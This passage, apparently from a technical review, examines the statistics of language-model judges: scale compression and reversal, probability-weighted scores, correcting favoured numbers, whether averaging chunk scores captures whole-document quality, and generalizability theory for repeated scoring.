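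Li and colleagues also analyze a judge that compresses the whole scale evenly into a shorter range. If it maps a true score of 1 to 6.0 and a true score of 10 to 9.6, two texts must differ by 2.5 points in true score for their scores to differ by one point. Even compression doesn't change the order of document averages, and anyone who knows the two limits can reverse it. In this example, an average of 7.8 corresponds to a true score of 5.5. The limits are hard to learn from the scores alone because, as Li and colleagues note, they can lie well beyond the lowest and highest scores observed.

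The numbers on a scale can themselves affect the judgement. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven judges score texts using the same criteria on a normal scale and on a reversed one, where 1 meant excellent. They converted the reversed scores back and counted how many matched the originals. Because judges do not always repeat their own scores, the researchers compared this figure with the agreement between two runs on the normal scale. For news summaries, Gemma-4-31B's scores matched 97.7% of the time between two normal runs, but 80.8% of the time between the normal and reversed scales. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 86.2% and 81.9%. Agreement fell by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and dataset.

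Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from the original and reversed scales, after converting the reversed scores back. This works if the judge adds half a point to every score, because the error is then +0.5 on one scale and −0.5 on the other. It fails if the judge favours the middle of the scale, because a 3 out of 5 is still a 3 after conversion. The reversal test can't detect that preference either. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided extreme ratings.

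Small changes to the prompt can move scores too. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge of financial advice that scored unrelated texts differently when its prompt included an example of a 4-point answer. This can shift the score of every chunk judged with the same prompt.

### Whether the steps are equal

An average treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Suppose document A has chunk scores of 4, 4 and 9, and document B has 5, 5 and 8. B has the higher average, 6.0 against 5.7. But if moving from 8 to 9 takes three times as much improvement as moving from 4 to 5, A is the better document despite its lower average.

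Describing each level of a scale in words doesn't make the steps between levels equal. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) uses a helpfulness scale on which a 4 is a perfect and comprehensive answer, a 3 is a successful answer that could be slightly more comprehensive, and a 2 is a partial answer with significant room for improvement. The step from 2 to 3 looks considerably larger than the step from 3 to 4.

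The even compression in Li and colleagues' work assumes that each step on the scale represents the same difference in quality. To test that assumption, researchers would need a separate measure of quality, such as how often people prefer a text scored 9 to one scored 8, compared with how often they prefer a 5 to a 4. An institution can also treat the steps as equal by convention, as universities do when they average marks. The average is then a legitimate mark, but it doesn't measure an amount of quality.

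### Likeliest score or mean score

A program can use the judge's most probable score, or it can multiply each possible score by its probability and add the results to get the mean.

*TrustJudge* argues for the mean over the most likely score with a proof that amounts to this example. A judge gives text A a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.1. It gives text B a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. Both texts have a most likely score of 4, but their means are 3.9 and 3.6, so only the means reflect the judge's greater uncertainty about B. The mean also loses information, because it is 3 both when the judge always gives a 3 and when it gives a 2 or a 4 with equal probability.

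*TrustJudge* measured how often a judge's scores for two texts conflicted with its own direct comparison of them. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the method reduced this rate from 23.3% to 14.9%. G-Eval, an earlier method of weighting scores by probability, reduced it to 15.8%, so most of the gain comes from weighting in general. A judge with fewer conflicts is more consistent with itself but may not be more accurate.

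The formula printed in *TrustJudge* contains an error. It applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, directly to the probabilities. If a judge were certain of a 5 on a five-point scale, the formula would give 3.5, because the other four scores would keep substantial weights. The accompanying text describes first converting the probabilities to logits (the raw values from which a model computes its probabilities), which avoids the error. Dividing each score's probability by the total for all valid scores gives the same result.

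*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods by how often the judge favoured the answer that people preferred. Four judges scored or compared pairs of answers, and the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, using the mean raised accuracy on one collection from 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 79% for Llama-3.1-8B.

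Ties explain most of the difference. The most likely scores were equal for 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and on those pairs the mean picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. On the other pairs, the methods were about equally accurate. The mean therefore helps mainly by separating texts that get the same whole-number score. This test cannot show whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

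Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring reduces the benefit. With scores rescaled to 0–1, asking for an explanation first cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039. The probabilities then depend on the explanation the judge has just written, and a different explanation might have led to a different score. Averaging several complete runs would include that variation.

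When scores are averaged across chunks, using the mean of the judge's score distribution for each chunk avoids the fixed rounding error of using the most likely score. But the mean can be worse at the top of the scale. If a judge gives a perfect chunk a 10 with probability 0.8 and a 7 with probability 0.2, the most likely score is correct and the mean is 0.6 too low.

Neither method corrects errors in the judge's probabilities. If a chunk deserves a 5 and the judge gives it an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 9 with probability 0.3, the most likely score is 3 points too high and the mean is 3.3 points too high.

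### Correcting for favoured numbers

To correct the probabilities, Asato and colleagues asked five open models to pick a random number on the scoring scale. An unbiased model would make every number equally likely, but Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends, and Qwen and Mistral tended to pick 1. These biases changed with the range of the scale and when the marking instructions came before the request.

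The correction makes favoured numbers less likely when the model marks a text. At full strength, it divides the probability of each score by the probability of the same number in the random task, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a judge is three times as likely to give a summary a 5 as a 4, so the mean is 4.75. If it is also three times as likely to pick 5 as 4 at random, the corrected probabilities are equal and the mean becomes 4.5. Asato and colleagues chose the strength of the correction using a separate set of texts with human scores.

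For the coherence of news summaries, scored from 1 to 5, the correction reduced the mean squared error averaged over the five models from 2.15 to 1.02 when the random-number request included the marking instructions, and to 1.79 when it did not. About two thirds of the larger reduction came from Llama, whose error fell from 4.86 to 1.12, while Mistral's hardly changed. Even after correction, scores were typically off by about one point. The uncorrected scores were already probability-weighted means, so weighting alone had not removed these errors.

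On the helpfulness scale, the correction reduced the mean squared error only from 1.75 to 1.69. Human raters gave 4 most often, but four of the five models gave most answers a 3. The models had shown little preference for 3 in the random task, so the correction made 3 even more likely. A judge can overuse a number when marking even if it doesn't favour that number elsewhere, and Asato and colleagues could detect this error only by comparing the models' scores with human ones.

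## Whether the quality of a document is the average of its parts

The first premise of the argument for convergence is that a document's true score is the mean of its chunks' true scores. If this is false, averaging can give the document the wrong score even when the judge scores every chunk correctly. Whether the premise is true depends on which quality the judge is scoring, so a better judge cannot make it true.

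### Properties that add up

A document's rate of spelling errors is the average of its chunks' rates, weighted by length. Suppose a report has one chunk of 3,000 words with 3 errors and another of 1,000 words with 5. The report has 8 errors in 4,000 words, or 2 per thousand. The chunks' rates are 1 and 5 per thousand, and their unweighted mean is 3. Weighting them by length gives (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 2, the correct rate.

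The share of claims that have support works the same way, except that the weight is the number of claims. *FactAlign* (2024), which describes a way to train models to write more accurate long answers, splits an answer into single statements. Each gets a 1 if a body of reference knowledge supports it and a 0 otherwise. If chunk i contains mᵢ statements, of which sᵢ have support, and the document contains M statements in all, the document's share is

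(s₁ + … + sₙ)/M = (m₁/M)(s₁/m₁) + … + (mₙ/M)(sₙ/mₙ).

The choice of weights can change the score a lot. If one chunk makes 18 claims, all supported, and another makes 2, both unsupported, then 90% of the document's claims are supported, but the plain mean of the chunks' scores is 50%. *ScholarStack* (2026) uses the plain mean to evaluate 64 machine-written sections of research papers, so that a section with many claims counts no more than a section with few. The plain mean suits a collection of separate texts better than the chunks of one document.

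How much a document tells its readers depends on how many distinct facts it contains, so the counts for its chunks can't simply be added together. If ten chunks each state the same five facts, the document supplies five facts rather than fifty.

### Properties that depend on several chunks at once

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) lists several kinds of plot hole, including contradictions of established facts, characters who act against their established motives, and storylines that the author never resolves. A judge cannot recognise these faults from one chunk. No single chunk contains the fault in an unresolved storyline, because the chunk that introduces the storyline is fine, and so is every later chunk that leaves it out.

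To find contradictions in stories, Li, Guo and colleagues (*Lost in Stories*, 2026) had a model extract suspicious passages and compare them in pairs. In one example, the name in a hospital file is Michael Johnson, but the name on the patient's identity card is Robert Wilson. A document of 40 chunks has 780 pairs, and a judge that scores each chunk separately compares none of them.

True statements can also mislead because of their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a model retell the events in a different order. In their example, a man's violence led to a breakup, after which the woman went out with someone else. The reordered version puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence. They measured how well various methods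 told accurate summaries from misleading ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. FactScore, which checks facts one at a time, scored 50.5 with GPT-4o mini as its model. The same model scored 64.2 when it compared the whole summary with the source, though only 58.6 on the subtlest reorderings.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) defines a paper as sound only if all its findings are sound. A finding is sound only if all the conclusions behind it are sound and jointly support it, and the same rule applies to conclusions and the results behind them. Suppose an argument has 40 necessary steps, one per chunk, and each has an independent 98% chance of being correct. The average chance per step is 98%, but the chance that all 40 are correct is only 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%. The requirement of joint support lowers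 the chance that the argument is sound even further, because a conclusion can go beyond its evidence even when every step is correct.

### Two novels with the same chapter scores

Two hypothetical detective novels, each ten chapters long, differ in one sentence of chapter 2. In both, the solution in chapter 9 depends on a lighthouse keeper having read a letter. In novel A, the sentence in chapter 2 shows the keeper reading a newspaper. In novel B, it mentions that he never learned to read, and nothing later explains how he could have read the letter.

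Each chapter of B is as good as its counterpart in A when read alone, so a perfect judge of separate chapters gives both novels the same scores: 7, 8, 7, 8, 6, 8, 7, 8, 9 and 7. The mean is 7.5. Suppose readers of the whole book would rightly give A an 8, but B only a 4 because its solution is impossible. The mean is then 0.5 too low for A and 3.5 too high for B.

No other way of combining the scores can distinguish the novels, because both have the same ten scores. The judge needs information about chapter 2 when it scores chapter 9. Suppose that this information lowers the score of chapter 9 in novel B from 9 to 3, and that chapter 9 is twice as long as each of the other chapters.

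| Rule | Novel A | Novel B, chapters scored alone | Novel B, chapter 9 scored with knowledge of chapter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Length-weighted mean | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Minimum | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Separate whole-document score, if correct | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Even when the judge can see the contradiction, the mean score falls by only 0.6. In a 40-chapter novel, the same fault would lower it by 0.15.

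The minimum is much more sensitive to a weak chunk, and it suits an argument in which every step is necessary. But it is too harsh on novel A, which has one weaker chapter. It also loses the main benefit of averaging, the partial cancellation of random errors, because it tends to select the chunk with the most unfavourable error. As a result, a long document would get a lower score than a short one of the same quality. If every chunk deserves an 8 and the judge's errors are independent and roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.2, the lowest of 10 scores averages about 6.2 and the lowest of 40 about 5.4.

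Weighting by length assumes that a passage matters in proportion to its word count. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) compared this assumption with human judgements of the importance of sections in 50 research papers. Length explained part of those judgements, but a small language model matched the human rankings better, with a correlation of 0.67. In the example, weighting by length helps only because the faulty chapter happens to be long.

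A separate whole-document score is a direct estimate of T. For *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), human readers rated five sampled passages from each machine-written book and then answered five more questions about the whole book, including how surprising its ending was. Agreement between the readers was low, at 0.17 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One reader's verdict on a whole book is therefore a noisy reference for checking a judge's score. A judge's whole-document score is also a single score, so its random error doesn't shrink as the document gets longer.

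### How much context to give with each chunk

A judge that sees a chunk alone may misread it. A term defined in chapter 1 looks unexplained in chapter 6, and a narrator's deliberate lie looks like a mistake. *ChunkRank* (2026) measured a related loss in question answering. On questions that required evidence from several places, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 34.6 with chunked documents and 55.1 with whole ones. On other questions, chunking made almost no difference. The documents were short and the chunks very small, so the loss may not be the same size for chapters.

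Giving the judge a summary of the earlier text reduces misreading, but the judge then no longer scores the chunks independently, because a mistake in the summary can affect many scores. The summary also has to contain the right details. Someone summarising chapter 2 of novel B has little reason to mention that the keeper cannot read, which becomes important only seven chapters later. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes this problem in systems that write novels from a running summary, where details that seem minor disappear before they matter in a later chapter.

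The judge can instead read the complete text but score only one part of it at a time. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, tested this on translations, where the judge lists errors and the errors determine the score. The judge listed fewer errors when it evaluated a whole document at once than when it evaluated the same document in pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists averaged about 300 tokens per document when it evaluated the whole document at once, and about 1,000 in total when it evaluated the segments separately. Domhan and Zhu suggest that models rarely encounter such long replies, since 99% of the ordinary chat replies they examined were shorter than 516 tokens.

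When the judge saw the full source and translation but was asked about one sentence at a time, the number of errors it reported varied much less with document length. This method cannot penalise a sentence that the translator left out, because there is no translated sentence to ask about. A judge that scores a story in chunks would miss an unresolved storyline for the same reason.

Wan and Chen used a similar method to count contradictions in stories of up to 100,000 words. When a judge read a whole story, the number of contradictions it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% between stories of 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar amount again at 100,000. They attribute the fall to the judge being unable to list every contradiction in such a long text. So they placed a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words and told the judge to report a contradiction only if the later of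 the two conflicting statements came after the marker, though it could still use everything before the marker as evidence. Measured this way, the rate for one writing system rose from 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in the shortest stories to 11.8 in the longest.

This method assigns each contradiction to the chunk in which its later half appears, so if a judge covers every chunk with all the earlier text in view, the chunk counts sum to the document's total. The total still gives a change in a character's eye colour the same weight as an impossible solution to the murder. Wan and Chen report contradictions separately from writing quality, which is useful because stories with similar writing scores can differ widely in how often they contradict themselves. At 100,000 words, two systems using the same model scored 8.96 and 9.20 out of 10 for writing but had 11.8 and 7.2 contradictions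 per 10,000 words.

### Four ways to score a novel

Yang and Jin compared chapter averaging with other methods on LongStoryEval, their collection of 600 novels. The books came out between 2024 and January 2025, after the judges' training data ended. The reference score for each of the 150 test books was its average rating on Goodreads, where readers rate books from 1 to 5.

For chapter averaging, the judge scored each chapter using a plot summary of the earlier ones as context. With running updates, it revised its review and scores after every chapter. For the summary method, a model condensed the book into a plot summary, a character analysis and some excerpts for the judge to score. In one-pass reading, the judge received the complete text, which was possible only for books within its input limit.

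The results are Kendall correlations, multiplied by 100. A Kendall correlation is the share of all pairs of books that the judge and the readers put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a result of 15.2 means that the judge agrees with the readers on 57.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 | Pairs in the readers' order, GPT-4o |
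|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter averaging | 15.2 | 15.1 | 58% |
| Summary | 13.4 | 14.4 | 57% |
| Running updates | 10.9 | 11.6 | 55% |
| One-pass reading (subset of books) | 5.5 | 4.8 | 53% |

Chapter averaging matched readers' rankings better than running updates did with all six judges, and better than summaries did with five of them, but the margins are small. Over 150 books, a judge whose ranking was unrelated to the readers' would still typically have a correlation about 5.5 points above or below zero, so GPT-4o's 1.8-point gap between chapter averaging and summaries is weak evidence. The six judges' results are also not independent, because they all scored the same books.

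Yang and Jin noticed that running updates made early assessments persist. A judge that rated the opening chapters highly hardly lowered its assessment when later ones had problems, and one that rated them poorly hardly raised it when later ones were better. Running updates also cost the most, at $499 for five evaluations of the test set with GPT-4o, compared with $416 for chapter averaging and $94 for summaries.

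The best result came from a much smaller model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 books. It scored 27.7, or agreement on about 64% of pairs. It read only summaries, so training on readers' opinions mattered more than the choice of how to divide the text.

These results are only indirect evidence on whether a novel's quality is the average of its chapters' quality. Chapter averaging may have come first because it reduces random error, even if a novel's quality is not that average. A Kendall correlation also depends only on the order of the books, so the averages could all be too high without affecting it. GPT-4o's scores for separate aspects do hint at a difference between properties that add up across chapters and those that don't. Chapter averaging clearly beat summaries on writing and language (10.2 against 4.5), but not on plot (14.3 against 15.3). DeepSeek-v2.5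 did not repeat this pattern, since chapter averaging led on plot as well (17.2 against 13.4).

The six judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may have changed how the methods rank. One-pass reading has the most room to improve. Wan and Chen found that their 2026 judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was no worse at finding planted contradictions when 100,000 words came before them, but finding specific faults is a narrower task than giving a novel a fair overall score.

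### What one altered sentence does to a whole-document score

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, measured how much a single sentence affects a judge's score for a complete text. They took passages of up to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and altered one sentence by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. Seven models then rated, from 0 to 100, how close in meaning each altered passage was to the original. The scores measure similarity rather than quality, but they show how a judge weighs one change against the rest of a text.

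If a passage's score were the average of its sentences' scores, a passage of k sentences in this test would score at least 100(k − 1)/k, because the k − 1 unchanged sentences would score 100 each and the altered one at least 0. For ten sentences, this minimum is 90. GPT-4o's mean scores were below the minimum at nearly every length, so they cannot be averages of this kind. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash had mean scores above it at every length, which is compatible with averaging but doesn't prove it.

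All seven models gave higher scores as the passages got longer and the altered sentence became a smaller part of them. This is different from the tendency of some judges to reward longer essays for their length. When passages had 15 to 19 sentences and one was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of them at 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. A reversed claim can therefore have almost no effect on the score, even in a text that takes a minute to read.

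Some judges' scores depended on where the altered sentence was. GPT-4o deducted up to 5.3 points more, and Gemma 4 up to 6.0 points more, when it was in the first half of the passage than in the second. For the other five judges, the difference was at most about one point. The effect also depends on the prompt. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of the score bands, Gemma's difference for negated sentences fell from 6.0 points to 0.9.

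Aksoy and colleagues also replaced the surrounding sentences with text from an unrelated article. This raised the scores in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and type of alteration, by up to 9.7 points. They suggest that related sentences can contradict the altered one, so the same alteration lowers the score more when they surround it. A judge that scored each sentence alone would miss these contradictions.

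### Reports, theses and papers

In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) tested a system that scores the parts of a thesis separately. They used 80 German-language theses averaging 110 pages and divided each into five parts, from introduction to conclusion. The system scored each part on several criteria and combined the results in a weighted mean. Its scores for the parts differed from the supervisors' by 11.2% on average, while two supervisors of the same thesis differed by 4.4%.

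Gursahaney and colleagues asked 84 supervisors how much each criterion should count, but the best set of weights from this survey reduced the difference only to 10.9%, a change well within chance variation. A weighted mean always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so if the scores on all the criteria are close together, changing the weights cannot change the mean much. The comparison covered only the separate parts, not whether their scores average to the right mark for the thesis, and it left out consistency between chapters.

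Some evidence suggests that the quality of a research report is not a simple average of its scores on separate criteria. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared several scoring rules with three experts' overall ratings of 72 reports. The share of equally weighted rubric items that a report satisfied had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' ratings. Balancing the levels of the rubric raised this to 0.72, and the benchmark's final rule reached 0.83. In *DEER* (2025), a single overall score correlated fairly well with expert ratings of 45 reports, and the correlation was highest when the judges also had expert guidance for the specific task. Both studies divide quality by criterion rather than by chunk, so they show only that equal weights are not a safe default.

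Whole-document judges also make mistakes on such texts. Chen and colleagues found that a long, well-structured answer full of background can look complete to a judge even when it doesn't address the user's main question. Some of their judgements failed outright because the document, its references and the rubric together exceeded the model's input limit.

A judge that has the complete text may still miss a broken argument. Dycke and Gurevych planted flaws in 133 published AI papers, for example by changing a claim to outperform certain earlier systems into a claim to outperform all existing models. They made 391 flawed versions and 540 with only harmless changes, such as British spelling. Twelve automatic reviewers, using models up to GPT-4.1, reviewed them. The flaws had no significantly greater effect than the harmless changes on the overall score, the tone of the review or the number of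 comments about soundness. A simulated reviewer given information about each flaw did produce significantly different reviews, so the test could detect a reaction. Running the same test on a current judge would show whether its whole-document score reflects the faults that chunk scores miss.

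## How much scores vary when the same text is scored again

Averaging repeated scores of a text reduces random error but not bias, so how much it helps depends on which sources of variation change between repeats.

### Sources of variation

Part of the variation comes from the random sampling of tokens. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. When eleven of the models scored a smaller set of essays repeatedly at temperature zero, the variance between repeats fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the model.

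The variation that remains at temperature zero usually comes from rounding. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and the order can depend on what other requests the computer is handling. If two scores are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one the model picks. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT 4o-mini scored one article five times. The model's probability for a score of 3 was 82% in two replies, 92% in two others and 90% in the fifth.

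Both kinds of variation differ from call to call, so repeat scoring averages them away. The wording of the instructions is the same in every repeat, so its effect remains. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how sensitive judges were to rewording, with 0.10 as the limit for acceptable consistency. When one judge scored news summaries, its sensitivity was 0.04 for relevance but 0.92 for factual consistency, so the result of a wording test on one criterion may not hold for another.

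The model version also affects every repeated score. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a provider replaces a model with a newer version halfway through a project, the later texts can appear much better or worse than the earlier ones.

### Repeat scoring in 2026

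Recent judges repeat most of their scores when the prompt and model stay the same. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in three runs at temperature zero. *ListQA* (2026) reports 86% to 90% identical scores over five runs of the open model GPT-OSS-120B at a temperature of 0.7. The overall scores of the systems being tested changed by at most 0.0017 on a scale of 0 to 1, because the changes in individual scores largely cancelled out.

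*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reported a lower share, 68.6%, when a judge scored eight computer transcriptions of each of 39 tables three times. Most of the differences were zero, but the largest was 25 points. All three runs agreed on the best transcription, or on the same tie for best, for only 41% of the tables. Small variations matter more when someone uses the scores to choose between similar texts.

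These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because agreement is harder to reach with more runs or a finer scale, and easier when a judge gives most texts similar scores.

*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) tested the effect of averaging by having a model score one image 5,000 times. The standard deviation of the average fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of scores averaged, as expected for independent scores. The researchers settled on 50 runs because further runs gained little. Averaging 50 scores reduces the standard deviation to about a seventh of a single score's, and halving it again would take 150 more runs.

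### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational testing developed generalizability theory to separate the sources of variance in scores. They use the term "facet" for each condition that could have been different, such as the rater, the task or the wording of the instructions. They collect scores under several versions of each facet and estimate how much variance each facet contributes.

Suppose a judge scores many texts under several wordings, more than once under each. A score then has five parts:

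score = overall mean + text effect + wording effect + text-by-wording interaction + repeat error.

The wording effect is how much a wording raises or lowers scores on average. The interaction is the further amount that wording adds to or subtracts from a particular text's score, for instance because it draws attention to a fault that only this text has. The repeat error changes with every call.

Write A for the variance of the text effects, W for that of the wording effects, I for that of the interactions and R for that of the repeat errors. If someone averages r repeats under each of w wordings, the coefficient for relative ranking is

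G = A / (A + I/w + R/(wr)).

This is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from the texts, when all texts are scored under the same wordings. W is absent because a wording that lowers every score by one point doesn't change the ranking. It does matter when the score itself counts, as with a pass mark. The coefficient for absolute scores therefore includes it:

Φ = A / (A + W/w + I/w + R/(wr)).

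The table uses invented variances of A = 2.0, W = 0.3, I = 0.4 and R = 0.6 on a ten-point scale. The standard error is the square root of everything in the denominator of Φ except A.

| Wordings | Repeats of each | Scores per text | Relative (G) | Absolute (Φ) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
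| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

Five wordings used once each do better than any number of repeats under one wording. For a fixed number of scores, adding a new wording is always at least as good as adding a repeat in this model, because it divides W and I as well as R. The advantage disappears if W and I are close to zero, so the variances have to be estimated for the specific judge and task.

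The same calculation applies to a document split into chunks. If a judge scores 40 chunks once each under one wording, the wording effect is common to all 40 scores. The standard error of their average is √(0.3 + (0.4 + 0.6)/40) ≈ 0.57, and almost all of it comes from the wording. Dividing the chunks evenly and at random among five wordings requires the same number of calls and reduces the standard error to √(0.3/5 + (0.4 + 0.6)/40) ≈ 0.29. This assumes the interactions are independent from chunk to chunk. If a wording produces especially low scores for one author's style, part of the interaction is also common to the whole document and shrinks only with more wordings.

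Like the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, G and Φ rise when the texts differ more in quality, even if the judge is no more precise. The standard error doesn't have this problem and is more useful for deciding whether a particular text meets a standard.

In Sunkavalli's estimates, differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeats for 7.8%. Another 16.7% came from some models being harsher than others, and 14.3% from models disagreeing about particular essays. More repeats from one model could remove only the 7.8%, leaving the variance due to the choice of model.

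Rewording the instructions can also change which models are more lenient than others. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the models kept nearly the same order from harshest to most lenient (a Kendall correlation of 0.89). After a rewording of English instructions for a different set of essays, the correlation was only 0.56.

*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 4,315 essays in which language models were adequate for ranking essays but less reliable for judging whether an essay met a fixed standard.

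### Human and AI raters of AP Chinese writing

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied the method to writing tasks from AP Chinese, an American exam that can earn school pupils college credit. Thirty college students each wrote two stories based on picture sequences and answered two emails. Two trained examiners and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each of the 120 texts an overall score from 0 to 6, plus separate scores for task completion, delivery and language use.

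The table gives the main variance components of the overall scores. A student-by-task component means students' results differ between tasks of the same type. The last row combines the three-way interaction with the variance that the other components don't explain.

| Source of variance | Examiners, stories | Examiners, emails | AI models, stories | AI models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
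| Rater | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Task × rater | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Student × task × rater, and residual | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |

The AI models differed less from each other in average harshness than the examiners did, but much more in how they scored particular texts. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the relative coefficient for the combined score was 0.81 for examiners and 0.71 for AI models. For emails alone, it was 0.72 for examiners and 0.51 for AI models.

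The components can predict what other designs would achieve. For the AI models' email scores, the coefficient with two tasks and two raters is

0.345 / (0.345 + 0.433/2 + 0.021/2 + 0.396/4) ≈ 0.51.

An unlimited number of AI raters would remove the last two terms but raise reliability only to 0.61, because there would still be just two emails per student. Using four emails per student would help more, raising reliability to 0.67 with only two raters.

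The analysis identifies rater error only through disagreement among raters, so it cannot detect a mistake they all make. If all seven models misread the same email in the same way, the error goes into the student-by-task component, as though the student had done worse on that task. If they all underrate a student's writing on every task, the error goes into the student component and makes the scores look more reliable.

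The estimates are also imprecise because the study had only 30 students and two examiners. Each model scored each text once, so the study cannot separate the score a model would give a text on average from the variation caused by random token sampling. The newest models tested date from about the start of 2025, and later models may be more consistent.

### Variance that one prompt cannot reveal

A reliability coefficient can only account for conditions that vary in the data, such as the prompt. In a pilot by Zhu, a judge scored 20 answers twice under one prompt and gave the same scores both times, so the coefficient for repeat scoring was a perfect 1.000. That coefficient doesn't measure how accurate the scores were or how much they would have changed under another prompt.

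Zhu notes that the main study used a single prompt and so did not measure how much scores vary with the phrasing of the instructions. To measure this, Zhu proposes scoring the same 210 answers under three paraphrases of the instructions, with the checklist unchanged, and tests the design by simulation. In one scenario, the simulated judge always repeated its scores under a given phrasing, but scores varied between phrasings, with a variance of 0.175. The design recovered this variance on average and gave an absolute coefficient of 0.865 instead of 1.000. But estimates of the variance from single studies were very unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.183, so three phrasings can show that wording affects scores but not establish by how much.

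Besides the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, Zhu examined two statistics that readers could mistake for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of five claims out of ten, the judge made the correct decision for 92.8% of the answers.

The dependability index, a version of Φ for pass marks, was only 0.60. It compares average squared distances from the pass mark, so it isn't a percentage of correct decisions. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81. It treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list and estimates how likely an answer is to get the same result on the complete list. When Zhu computed both statistics from the correct verdicts, they came to 0.54 and 0.78, slightly lower than for the judge with its mistakes, so neither can be read as the judge's accuracy.

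### Averaging repeated scores of journal articles

Some of the largest tests of repeat scoring use articles from the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment that scores research from 1 to 4 stars. The assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so researchers usually compare a model's scores with the average for the department that submitted each article. Thelwall and Yang made this comparison for 96,800 articles, giving ChatGPT 4o-mini only the title and abstract of each.

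Thelwall and Yang suggest that scoring an article repeatedly helps because it reveals the model's uncertainty. Thirty scores of 3 indicate an ordinary 3-star article, while twenty-five 3s and five 4s suggest a slightly better one. The gain from averaging depends on how often the scores change. In *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), averaging five scores raised the correlation with departmental averages by 8% for Google's Gemini, which gave 45% of articles the same score all five times. The gain was between 0.1% and 2% for Gemma, a smaller Google model that gave 95.7% of articles the same score all five times.

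A short calculation shows where such gains level off. Suppose two repeats of the same judge have a correlation of c across articles. The average of n repeats then has a variance of c + (1 − c)/n times that of a single score, while its covariance with the human scores is unchanged. Its correlation with those scores is therefore larger by a factor of

1/√(c + (1 − c)/n).

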